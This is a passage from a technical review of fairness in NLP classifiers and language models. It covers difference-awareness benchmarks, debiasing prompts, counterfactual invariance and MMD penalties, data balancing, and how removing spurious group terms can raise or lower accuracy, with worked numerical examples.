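| Cultural appropriation | Normative | A white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet as a costume, but a Lakota tribal member need not |

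Each question offers three answers: the first group, the second group, or no difference. In half of the questions a difference matters, and in the other half "no difference" is correct. Of the 1,000 questions where a difference matters, let A be the number for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the wrong group, and C the number for which it answers "no difference". Of the other 1,000, let D and E be the numbers for which it picks the first and the second group. The two scores are

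DiffAware = A / (A + B + C) and CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

DiffAware measures how often the model recognises a difference that matters, and CtxtAware falls when the model also picks a group when there is no difference. If A = 600, B = 100, C = 300 and D + E = 300, DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and CtxtAware is 600/900 ≈ 0.67. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about one third on both.

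Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

They then added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. One of the prompts says that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither men nor women were. The exception was the asylum benchmark, where Wang and colleagues suspect that a model told to be unbiased chooses granting asylum to one group over denying it to both.

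On the descriptive benchmarks, the fall in DiffAware means more factual errors, which is clear evidence that a crude instruction to be fair can suppress correct information about groups. The falls were larger on the normative benchmarks, but the evidence there is weaker. The correct answers depend on value judgements, for example that affirmative action is right where a group is underrepresented, and someone who rejects that judgement could see a lower score as an improvement. Some models may also have simply followed a prompt that told them to ignore group membership. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the results don't show what retraining or erasure would do to a classifier.

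Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that encourage models to recognise differences between groups. These could raise DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so the models became more likely to distinguish between groups but no better at doing so only when appropriate.

### Missing ability or a default to equal treatment

A reply from October 2026 argues that the ability is often present but unused. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models replace a hard question, whether a difference matters and what follows from it, with the easy rule of treating everyone the same. Their method splits the task into two stages:

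1. The model reads two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about helping the least advantaged, and decides which applies to the question.
2. The model answers the question with its first decision in view.

They compared this two-stage method with four others on ten models and the four normative benchmarks. It had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 comparisons, and a method that shows the model two solved questions from the same benchmark had the highest in ten of the other twelve. Supplying Rawls's principles without the two stages did worse in almost every case, so the gain doesn't come from the principles alone. They also confirmed the effect of debiasing prompts on newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score on affirmative action was 77% when it answered directly but averaged 25% across three follow-up prompts, two of which asked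 for an unbiased answer.

DiffAware covers only the questions where a difference matters. The table also shows accuracy on all 2,000 questions of each benchmark. Both scores are averages over the ten models from the published results.

| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct answer | DiffAware, two stages | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33.0% | 52.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
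| Harmful phrases | 24.1% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 71.9% |
| Affirmative action | 56.8% | 85.0% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Cultural appropriation | 42.9% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The models did improve on the first two benchmarks. On affirmative action, DiffAware rose by 28 points but accuracy did not change, because the models lost as much on questions that call for equal treatment as they gained on the others. The same happened on a smaller scale with cultural appropriation.

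The first-stage decisions help explain this. Each principle is correct for half of the questions, but Llama-3-8B chose the difference principle at least 98.9% of the time on every benchmark. Most of the other models were also far from an even split on most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models still take the shortcut, but now in the first stage. When they supplied the correct first-stage decision, average accuracy on affirmative action rose from 55% to 77%. The models could apply the correct principle when given it, but were poor at choosing it themselves. On the two benchmarks about harm, supplying the correct decision or its opposite made little difference.

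The direct answers don't always fit the theory either. On harmful phrases, Llama-3-8B gave the equal-treatment answer to about 92% of the questions where it was correct, as expected of a model that defaults to equality. But on harmful assumptions, the published scores imply that six of the ten models almost never gave that answer, even where it was correct.

Zhang and colleagues also searched seven of the models for neurons (individual units in a model's layers) linked to each principle. They gave a model the same affirmative action question with either the correct first-stage decision or its opposite, and recorded which neurons changed most. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer most linked to difference lowered DiffAware by 14.2 points on average. Switching off those most linked to equality lowered accuracy on equal-treatment questions by 20.4 points. Switching off random neurons lowered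 these scores by 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

These neurons affect the answers, but they may represent the instruction the model has just received rather than a general idea of fairness. When the models answered directly, the equality neurons were the more active set on over 70% of questions in six of the seven models, and on 1,963 of 2,000 questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model's scores imply that it picked one group in at least 1,215 of the 2,000 affirmative action questions, so the activity of these neurons is a poor guide to its answers.

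Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found the opposite default when they asked Llama-3-8B directly whether a correct answer requires recognising a difference between groups. They used 1,624 questions from all eight benchmarks, and yes was right for 50.2% of them. The model said yes in 88.6% of its answers, apparently excluding unusable ones, and was correct on only 11.3% of the questions that call for equal treatment.

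Training on explained examples raised overall accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Accuracy on equal-treatment questions rose to 72.6%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 65%, so the whole gain came from learning when groups should be treated alike. The first stage of this training also made some of the model's explanations more harmful. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the model now correctly said yes, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. A further round of training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6%.

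## What invariance to group terms guarantees when the data change

A classifier that ignores which group a text is about will mislabel cases like "That's so gay". But a change in the link between group and label can't cause it to make errors, and this protection could matter more on new data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when the protection holds. Their theory covers any attribute of a text, though most of their examples come from product and film reviews.

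### Counterfactual invariance

Let Z be an attribute, such as the group a comment is about. Let X(z) be the text the author would have written if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

This resembles Garg and colleagues' counterfactual fairness with a tolerance of zero, except that X(z′) reflects everything in the text that would have changed, not just the listed group terms. Someone writing about straight people instead of gay people might also choose another topic or tone, so swapping words from a list only approximates X(z′).

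Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts according to cause and effect:

- The unaffected part would be the same whatever the attribute, and it may bear on the label. A threat like "I know where you live" could appear in a comment about anyone.
- The irrelevant part varies with the attribute but has no bearing on the label, like "gay" in "Some people are gay".
- The shared part varies with the attribute and also bears on the label, like "gay" in "That's so gay".

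A part of the text can be as diffuse as its tone, and the theory applies even if nobody identifies that part. An invariant classifier can use only the part unaffected by the group terms.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function that is invariant to an attribute can use only variables that the attribute doesn't influence. If the attribute influences every feature of a text, even slightly, the only exactly invariant classifier gives every text the same score. For real text, developers can probably achieve approximate invariance at most.

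### Causal direction, confounding and selection

The effect of invariance depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. The first case is called the causal direction, and an example is raters reading a comment and then deciding whether it is toxic. In the second, the anti-causal direction, a person's job might be the label that shapes what their biography contains.

The attribute and the label can also be associated for reasons that have nothing to do with the text:

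- Confounding means that a common cause influences both. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may be quicker to mark reviews as helpful. Positive reviews will then tend to have more helpful votes, even if being positive doesn't make a review any more helpful.
- Selection means that the attribute and the label both influence which texts enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will look better liked than it is.

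Write R for the unaffected part, ⊥ for "is statistically independent of" and a vertical bar for "given". The association between label and attribute is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | R, Z.

The condition is that the rest of the text adds no information about the label once we know the unaffected part and the attribute. This fails for "That's so gay", where the shared part matters.

### What invariance implies for ordinary data

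Invariance is impossible to check directly because nobody sees the text an author would have written about another group. But it has consequences that appear in ordinary data. These depend on the causal structure, and Veitch and colleagues proved them for three such structures.

| How the data arose | What an invariant classifier satisfies | Matching fairness measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label, possible confounding, no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z | Demographic parity |
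| Text causes label, possible selection, no confounding, purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Equalised odds |
| Label causes text | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Equalised odds |

Biographies illustrate the last row. Nursing vocabulary is more common in women's biographies because more nurses are women. An invariant classifier uses this vocabulary, so it predicts "nurse" more often for women, which violates demographic parity. Among nurses, the vocabulary has no link to gender, so the classifier recognises male and female nurses equally often.

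With confounded toxicity labels, the reverse holds. Suppose raters are stricter on some forums, those forums discuss gay people more, and swearing, the unaffected part here, is equally common everywhere. An invariant classifier then flags the same share of comments whichever group they mention. But a comment on a strict forum needs less swearing to be labelled toxic, so toxic comments about gay people contain less swearing on average. The classifier will miss more of them, which violates equalised odds.

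This gives developers a reason to prefer one fairness measure over another for a given dataset, though Veitch and colleagues leave open whether choosing on this basis is ethically sound. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds two cases. If the group influences the recorded label but not the true one, invariance corresponds to demographic parity. The paper's example is a record of crimes in which race affects whether police report an offence but not whether it happened. Prejudiced annotation would have a similar structure. If the group influences which texts enter the data through their content, invariance corresponds to calibration.

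To train a classifier towards invariance, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss, with a weight λ. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[g] − E_Q[g]| over a family of smooth functions g.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is zero when they are identical. The marginal penalty is the MMD between the classifier's score distributions for the two values of the group attribute Z, and it pushes the classifier towards demographic parity. The conditional penalty sums the MMDs computed separately for each label, which pushes towards equalised odds. Both penalties, like concept erasure, need group labels but no rewritten texts.

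A classifier can meet the right independence condition without being invariant, just as equal error rates don't guarantee equal scores for swapped texts. Fawkes and Evans proved that such conditions alone put no limit on how often the output changes when the attribute does. Anthis and Veitch treat independence and invariance as equivalent, but they assume that causal effects never cancel exactly. That assumption seems risky for a classifier trained with a penalty, because training can reduce the penalty by making effects cancel.

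The gap between the conditional penalty and exact invariance can also preserve useful signal. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds even if it labels "That's so gay" toxic and "That's so straight" harmless. The conditional penalty therefore allows some use of the shared part, which exact invariance rules out.

### The transfer guarantee

Two datasets are causally compatible if they have the same causal structure and the same overall share of each label, and differ only in confounding or selection. For example, toxic comments might be equally common in both but target different groups.

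Take the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data, measured by squared error or log loss. Veitch and colleagues proved that it also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on every causally compatible dataset, provided one of these conditions holds:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and there may be selection but no confounding.
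- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, there may be confounding but no selection, and the confounder's effect simply adds to that of the text.

The argument for the anti-causal case is short. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | R) = P(R | Y) P(Y) / P(R).

The distribution of the unaffected part R given the label, P(R | Y), is the same in both datasets, and P(Y) is the same by assumption. By Bayes' rule, these two determine P(Y | R), so the best prediction of the label from R is also the same in both.

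The additivity condition excludes cases where the confounder changes what the text means for the label. If swearing counts as toxic on one forum but not on another, a classifier can't learn the second forum's rule from the first forum's data, however much there is. Additivity is a strong assumption for a yes-or-no label, because probabilities can't go above one.

The guarantee compares the classifier only with other invariant classifiers, so a classifier that uses the group could still do better. It also requires the overall share of toxic texts to stay fixed. Surana's shift from Civil Comments to hate speech data breaks that condition.

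*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for data pooled from several sources, such as hospitals with different rates of a condition. An invariant classifier's expected loss stays constant when these rates change, as long as the overall rate doesn't. When the text causes the label, the paper also explicitly requires that changing the attribute never changes the correct label, a condition that asymmetric counterfactuals violate by definition.

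### When the shared part is useful

The guarantee does not show whether the best invariant classifier is a good choice overall. To judge this, Veitch and colleagues compare the highest loss each classifier has on any causally compatible dataset, and prefer the classifier for which this loss is lowest.

In general, the best invariant classifier does not win this comparison, because it ignores the shared part even when that part is useful in every dataset. Their proof uses a text with a single feature, which is present exactly when the label is positive and the attribute is present:

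X = AND(Y, Z).

A slur could behave like this if it appeared in every toxic comment about one group and nowhere else. If the same author had written about another group, the slur would be absent, so an invariant classifier can't use it. If the slur is the only feature, the classifier must give every comment the same score.

Suppose half of all comments are toxic, half are about the group, and the two are independent, so that the slur appears in a quarter of comments. Scoring every comment 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Scoring comments with the slur 1 and all others 0.5 lowers the error to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. As long as half of all comments are toxic, the second rule has the lower error wherever the slur appears at all, no matter how the link between group and toxicity changes. This supports the worry about lost signal, because invariance here reduces accuracy without any benefit.

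If the association is purely spurious, however, the best invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance across compatible datasets, provided the conditions of the transfer guarantee hold and both labels occur with each value of the attribute. Any classifier that performs better by using the group when it is associated with toxicity will perform worse when the association reverses, and the compatible datasets include such reversals.

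Whether this worst case is the right standard depends on how the developer expects the data to change. Most nurses are women in most places, so a dataset in which most nurses are men may be unlikely. A reversal is easier to imagine for toxic comments, because the groups that people attack differ between forums.

### Three predictors compared

An invented example shows the trade-off when a group term has both a real effect and a spurious association. Half of all comments contain the term. Without it, the chance that a comment is toxic is always 0.2. With it, the chance is 0.9 in the training data, but the term's true effect would only raise it to 0.6. The other 0.3 comes from how the data arose. Three predictors see only whether the term is present:

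- The ordinary predictor reproduces the training data and predicts 0.9 with the term and 0.2 without it.
- The invariant predictor gives both kinds of comment the average, 0.55.
- The effect-matched predictor lets the term move the prediction only by its true effect, assuming someone has estimated that correctly, and predicts 0.6 and 0.2.

If the true chance is p and the prediction is q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Suppose the true chance for comments with the term is 0.6 in the new data. The invariant predictor's expected squared error is then 0.24 + 0.0025 = 0.2425 on comments with the term and 0.16 + 0.1225 = 0.2825 on the others, which averages 0.2625.

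| Data | Chance with the term | Ordinary | Invariant | Effect-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.2475 | 0.17 |
| New, only the true effect remains | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.2625 | 0.20 |
| New, no difference remains | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.2825 | 0.24 |

When only the term's true effect remains, invariance does slightly more harm than ordinary training, which keeps an exaggerated version of that effect. When no difference remains, invariance is much better. The two perform equally well when the chance with the term is 0.55. Effect matching beats invariance whatever the chance with the term, as long as the chance without it stays at 0.2.

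These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but the theorem does not apply to them because it assumes that the overall share of toxic comments stays fixed. Here the share falls from 55% in training to 40% in the second row and 20% in the third, so part of the invariant predictor's error comes from overestimating how common toxic comments are.

The ranking can reverse even if the share of toxic comments stays at 55%. Suppose the probabilities swap in the new data, so that comments with the term are toxic with probability 0.2 and those without it with probability 0.9. Invariance protects against this kind of reversal. The invariant predictor's error stays at 0.2475, while the ordinary predictor's rises to 0.615 and the effect-matched predictor's to 0.45.

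The cost on the training data follows a general formula. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, proved that the best invariant predictor averages the ordinary predictions for a text and its counterfactual, weighted by how common each group is. That gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Compared with the best unrestricted predictor, perfect invariance raises the squared error by

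(variance of the group variable) × (average squared difference that the group makes to the expected label).

For two equally common groups coded 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25, so the increase in error is 0.25 × 0.7² = 0.1225, which is the difference between 0.2475 and 0.125 in the table. The proof assumes that the group is independent of everything else that shapes the text and that each text has one exact counterfactual. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a similar closed-form solution for predicting numerical outcomes.

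Zhou and colleagues also proved that training on each text and its exact counterfactual, both with the original label, produces the same predictor. Counterfactual data augmentation with perfect swaps therefore loses the same amount of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measure this loss on data like the training data, where some of the lost accuracy may have come from the spurious part of the association. In the example, the whole difference in the training data is 0.7, but only 0.4 of it is the term's real effect.

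### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on BERT. In one experiment, the model predicted whether Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery had high or low star ratings. The researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words, turning "the" into "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and arranged the training data so that each suffix went with one kind of rating 70% of the time. Switching the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual, which is almost never possible with real text.

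Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty is the right one. Switching the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Both figures come from penalised models, so they show the benefit of choosing the right penalty but not the total benefit of using one.

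The marginal penalty also reduced accuracy when it was strong enough to work. This is expected because 70% of reviews with one suffix had high ratings and only 30% of those with the other did, so a classifier that predicts high ratings equally often for both can't be right more than 80% of the time.

Two further tasks used real differences in sentiment. The attribute was whether a review had a low rating (one or two stars) or a high one (four or five). BERT predicted whether readers had found the review helpful in the causal task, and whether the product was in the "Clothing" category in the anti-causal task. The attribute and the label matched in 30% of cases in the training data, and this share varied across the test sets.

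Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association reversed, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance when the share reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty (marginal for helpfulness, conditional for clothing) were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data but lost much less accuracy on the rest. The researchers had created the link in the helpfulness task by requiring a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews, so the test fits the theory more neatly than most real shifts would.

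The last test used MultiNLI sentence pairs, with the presence of negation words as the attribute. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, which makes the task anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

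These results support the theory, but none of the experiments used gender or race, and the theory's stated limits matter for such attributes. The theory requires the unaffected part of the text to be statistically independent of the attribute, apart from the links in the assumed causal structure. If the two share another cause, the penalties discard more information than necessary. For example, if people who often write about one group also tend to swear more, the marginal penalty would discourage the classifier from using swearing as evidence of toxicity. It is also unclear how to apply the method to more complicated tasks such as question answering.

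### The wrong penalty

Choosing the wrong penalty can lower accuracy and also make a model more sensitive to the attribute it should ignore. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made BERT more sensitive to Veitch and colleagues' swaps of positive and negative adjectives. One likely explanation is that correct predictions differed between positive and negative reviews, because the training data linked sentiment to product category. A model can offset this difference by using sentiment words to shift its scores the other way. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) concludes more generally that enforcing the wrong independence condition can increase dependence on the spurious attribute.

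A penalty that is right for the original data can be wrong after a developer balances the data, which means resampling or reweighting it so that the attribute no longer predicts the label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing is safe in a simple anti-causal task but can distort a causal one.

Suppose positive reviews get helpful votes easily because of who reads them. A positive review that still gets few votes is probably very badly written, and a negative review that gets many is probably very well written. Balancing gives these unusual reviews more weight, so positive reviews in the balanced data are worse written on average than negative ones. Writing quality is then correlated with sentiment, so the marginal penalty will discourage the classifier from using it.

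Schrouff and colleagues tested this on Amazon helpfulness ratings, using artificial suffixes as the attribute. When the association disappeared at test time, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but overall accuracy was only 58%. Models with the marginal penalty were generally more accurate across test sets when trained on the original data than on the balanced data.

Both approaches can fail when there is a second confounder. In a task of detecting blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the attribute, the conditional penalty made error rates nearly equal for men and women, reducing the equalised odds gap from 0.243 to 0.001. However, worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 15%, with large variation between runs.

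### Later tests and language models

Evidence for the penalties is weaker outside the original experiments. Tan and colleagues compared 18 training methods on two sets of clinical notes and one set of hate speech, each pooled from several sources. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and the main test reversed these shares. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.57 with ordinary training and 0.58 with an MMD penalty. Discarding texts until source and label were unrelated raised it to 0.65.

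A conditional adversarial method, which aims for independence given the label, averaged only 0.56, so a badly chosen penalty is probably not the whole problem. Tan and colleagues repeated the tests on Civil Comments, with race as the attribute, and on hospital notes, with sex as the attribute. Resampling again helped consistently, while most other methods brought small, inconsistent gains. The researchers tested only one strength and direction of association in training, and kept the overall share of positive labels fixed.

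*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied invariance to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce the ones people prefer. They added the marginal and conditional penalties to reward models for Llama-3 8B and measured discrimination by how much gender, race and age changed the language model's yes-or-no decisions about people. The discrimination score was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.058 with the marginal penalty and 0.084 with the conditional one.

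They also trained the model to classify reviews as positive or negative, on data skewed so that all the positive reviews mentioned a certain concept, such as food or music. The accuracies below are averages of the published results over three concepts per dataset and over reviews with and without the concept.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
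| Yelp (local businesses) | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| IMDB (films) | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| Amazon (shoes) | 63% | 62% | 83% |

The conditional penalty was best on shoes and harmful on films, even though all three tasks are sentiment classification and so would seem to have the same causal structure and need the same penalty. The theory may still be right about the ideal case, but causal direction alone is evidently a poor guide to which penalty will work in practice.

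An open-ended answer has no label to compare, and sometimes it should depend on the group. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore label pairs of prompts before training. Their dataset has about 2,500 pairs that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender. A pair is invariant if both prompts should get the same response, dependent if the response requires the demographic information, and agnostic if either approach is acceptable. They encourage equal treatment only on the invariant pairs.

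The experiment started from a small Qwen model trained on 10,000 conversations without any reference to people. This model treated groups nearly alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reward training made it more helpful but also increased the differences in how it treated groups. The reward model was part of the cause, because it gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

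A direct remedy is to penalise the difference between the average rewards μ and μ′ for the two prompts in a pair:

½(μ − μ′)².

But a gap may only reflect the reward model's tendency to give higher scores under one of the prompts, whatever the response. The most successful version therefore swaps the group terms in one set of responses and scores both sets under the same prompt. In evaluations by other language models, this version gave the most consistent advice and tone and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Adding dependent pairs to the training data did not lower the quality of the responses to them.

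All four methods tested slowed the growth of the differences during training, but none stopped it. One of them, which penalises different word choices for the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short remarks about the person's group. The labels are also open to dispute, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge, because deciding when a person's race or gender should change an answer is a value judgement.

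## Why removal can lower accuracy even when the term adds no information

A classifier that ignores group terms loses accuracy when those terms provide evidence missing from the rest of the text. Its accuracy can also fall when the rest of the text is enough to determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, attribute this second loss to how training selects among models that fit the same data.

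### Lost information and changed learning

Let B₁ be the lowest error that any classifier could reach with the group terms, and B₀ the lowest without them. A classifier trained on limited data does worse than these ideals, by G₁ with the terms and G₀ without them. Removing the terms therefore changes the error by

(B₀ − B₁) + (G₀ − G₁).

The first bracket is the information lost by removing the terms. It can't be negative, because a classifier that sees the terms could always ignore them. The second bracket is the effect of removal on what the model learns from the rest of the text, and it can be positive or negative. More training data usually shrinks the second bracket but doesn't change the first.

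Khani and Liang study a case in which the group term adds no information about the label, because the rest of the text determines both. Removing the term also leaves the other features intact, whereas concept erasure can damage them. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from how the model learns. So a fall in accuracy after debiasing does not by itself show that the group terms carried real information about the label.

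### The smallest example

Suppose two features, z₁ and z₂, describe everything in a comment except the group term. They could be counts of two equally bad insults. The correct toxicity score is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂,

and the group term is a spurious feature s that follows from the same two numbers:

s = z₁ + a·z₂.

Here a describes how the term is associated with the second insult. The only training example, z = (1, 0) with s = 1 and label 2, contains no information about z₂.

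A model without s as an input needs a weight of 2 on z₁ to fit the example, but its weight on z₂ can be anything. If gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from zero, it finds the weights that fit the example with the smallest sum of squares, which are [2, 0].

A model that also sees s can split the work. With a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, it fits the example with a sum of squares of 2 instead of 4, so training prefers this solution. Its prediction is

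z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + a·z₂) = 2z₁ + a·z₂.

The model behaves as if it had learned the weights [2, a]. It has never seen the second insult, but its use of the group term gives that insult a weight of a. The correct weight is 2, so the error in the weight is |a − 2| with the term and 2 without it. Removing the term increases this error when a is between 0 and 4 and reduces it when a is outside that range. The table shows the results for a new comment z = (0, 1), whose correct score is 2.

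| a | Prediction with s | Prediction without s | Squared error with s | Squared error without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Suppose the training data contains one insult but not another. If people direct both at the same group, the term for that group helps the classifier recognise the unseen insult, but it misleads the classifier if people mostly use that insult against others. The term has no causal effect on the label in either case.

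### The general condition

With more features and examples, the training texts vary in some directions (combinations of features) and not in others. The model learns its weight on the group term from the directions it has seen. Khani and Liang proved that removing the term raises the error exactly when two things are true:

- The term and the label are related in the same way, positively or negatively, in the unseen directions as in the seen ones. Each unseen direction counts according to how much the test texts vary along it.
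- The learned weight on the term is less than twice the weight that would work best in the unseen directions.

In the smallest example, the best weight is 2/a and the learned weight is 1. The first condition gives a > 0 and the second gives a < 4.

Since the condition depends on the test texts, removing a term can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang give an example with three features, correct weights of [2, 2, 2] and a term s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on (1, 0, 0), the model with s has effective weights of [2, 2, −2], and the model without it learns [2, 0, 0]. Removing s raises the squared error from 0 to 4 on the text (0, 1, 0) but lowers it from 16 to 4 on (0, 0, 1).

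Removal can't raise the error if the label and the term depend on separate features and the test texts vary equally and independently in all directions. Real text doesn't vary this way, because some words are far more common than others and many occur together.

### Why balanced data do not settle the matter

Dixon and colleagues balanced the toxic and harmless comments for each over-represented group term. A model may still use a term after it no longer predicts the label.

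In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the label is y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training texts are (1, 0, 0, 0), with label 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with label 0. Since s equals 1 in both, it doesn't predict the label. The model still gives s a weight of 1/3, along with 2/3 on z₁ and −1/3 on z₂, because this reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 2/3.

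The test texts below also have s = 1 and equal numbers of both labels. The first two come from Khani and Liang, and the others show the opposite result. A negative value means the feature is below some reference level.

| Test text | Correct label | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
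| (−1, 1, 1, −2) | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |

Removing s helps on the first pair and hurts on the second, although the terms and labels are the same in both. Khani and Liang proved that such opposite cases exist for almost any pattern of terms and labels. A developer therefore can't determine whether removal will help by counting how often each term appears with each label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe a different limit of balancing. Suppose "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive in the training data, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the pairs and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would still leave longer combinations unbalanced, and if every combination were balanced, the model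 would have nothing to learn.

### Removing one spurious feature can expose another

Training that prefers small weights spreads weight across all the features that fit the training data. If one of those features is removed, the others get larger weights. Khani and Liang show this with an example in which the correct weights on z₁, z₂ and z₃ are [2, 2, 2], the single training text is z = (1, 0, 0), and there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃.

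When both features are present, each has a weight of 2/3 and the model behaves like [2, −2, −2]. Without s₂, the weight on s₁ rises to 1 and the model behaves like [2, −3, 0]. Removing s₂ therefore improves the model on texts that vary in z₃ but makes it worse on texts that vary in z₂. Similarly, a classifier without access to gender terms might rely more on names or race terms.

The effect was small in their test on photographs of celebrities, where earrings were a spurious feature for detecting lipstick. When the earrings feature took its most misleading value, the model was right 68.5% of the time if it could also use hair colour and 66.7% if it couldn't. Balancing can leave a similar gap. Schrouff and colleagues balanced a set of digit images for one spurious feature but not for a second, and accuracy fell from 77% on similar images to 65% once the second feature stopped predicting the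 label.

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy for some groups even if the model doesn't rely more on the remaining features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct label. Suppose the real evidence has a strength of 1 and two spurious features have strengths of 1.5 and 1. If the stronger spurious feature points to the wrong label and the weaker one to the correct label, the score is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model classifies the text correctly. Removing the weaker feature lowers the score to −0.5, and the model misclassifies the text.

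Alavi also proved that removing more spurious features never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, because the worst-off group is the one that all the remaining spurious features mislead. Simulations and tests with image classifiers showed the same pattern. The proof assumes that the features are independent once the label is known, which is unlikely for group terms and the words around them.

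Some evidence suggests that debiasing has side effects in language models too. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and they measured the results with a score that combined fluency and freedom from stereotypes. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because none of the tests involved classification and a worse score can reflect lost fluency rather than more stereotyping.

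### The toxicity experiment

Khani and Liang tested removal on about 11,000 Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms. Each term appeared in at least 30 toxic and 30 harmless comments. The classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on only 500 labelled comments. One version kept the terms, and the other replaced them all with the same placeholder, as in the blindness method. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

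| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with the most misleading term |
|---|---|---|
| With identity terms | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Without identity terms | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Without identity terms, with self-training | 89.6% | 89.6% |

In the last column, a comment counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right whichever identity term it contains. Removal lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points and raised accuracy on this stricter measure by 14.1 points.

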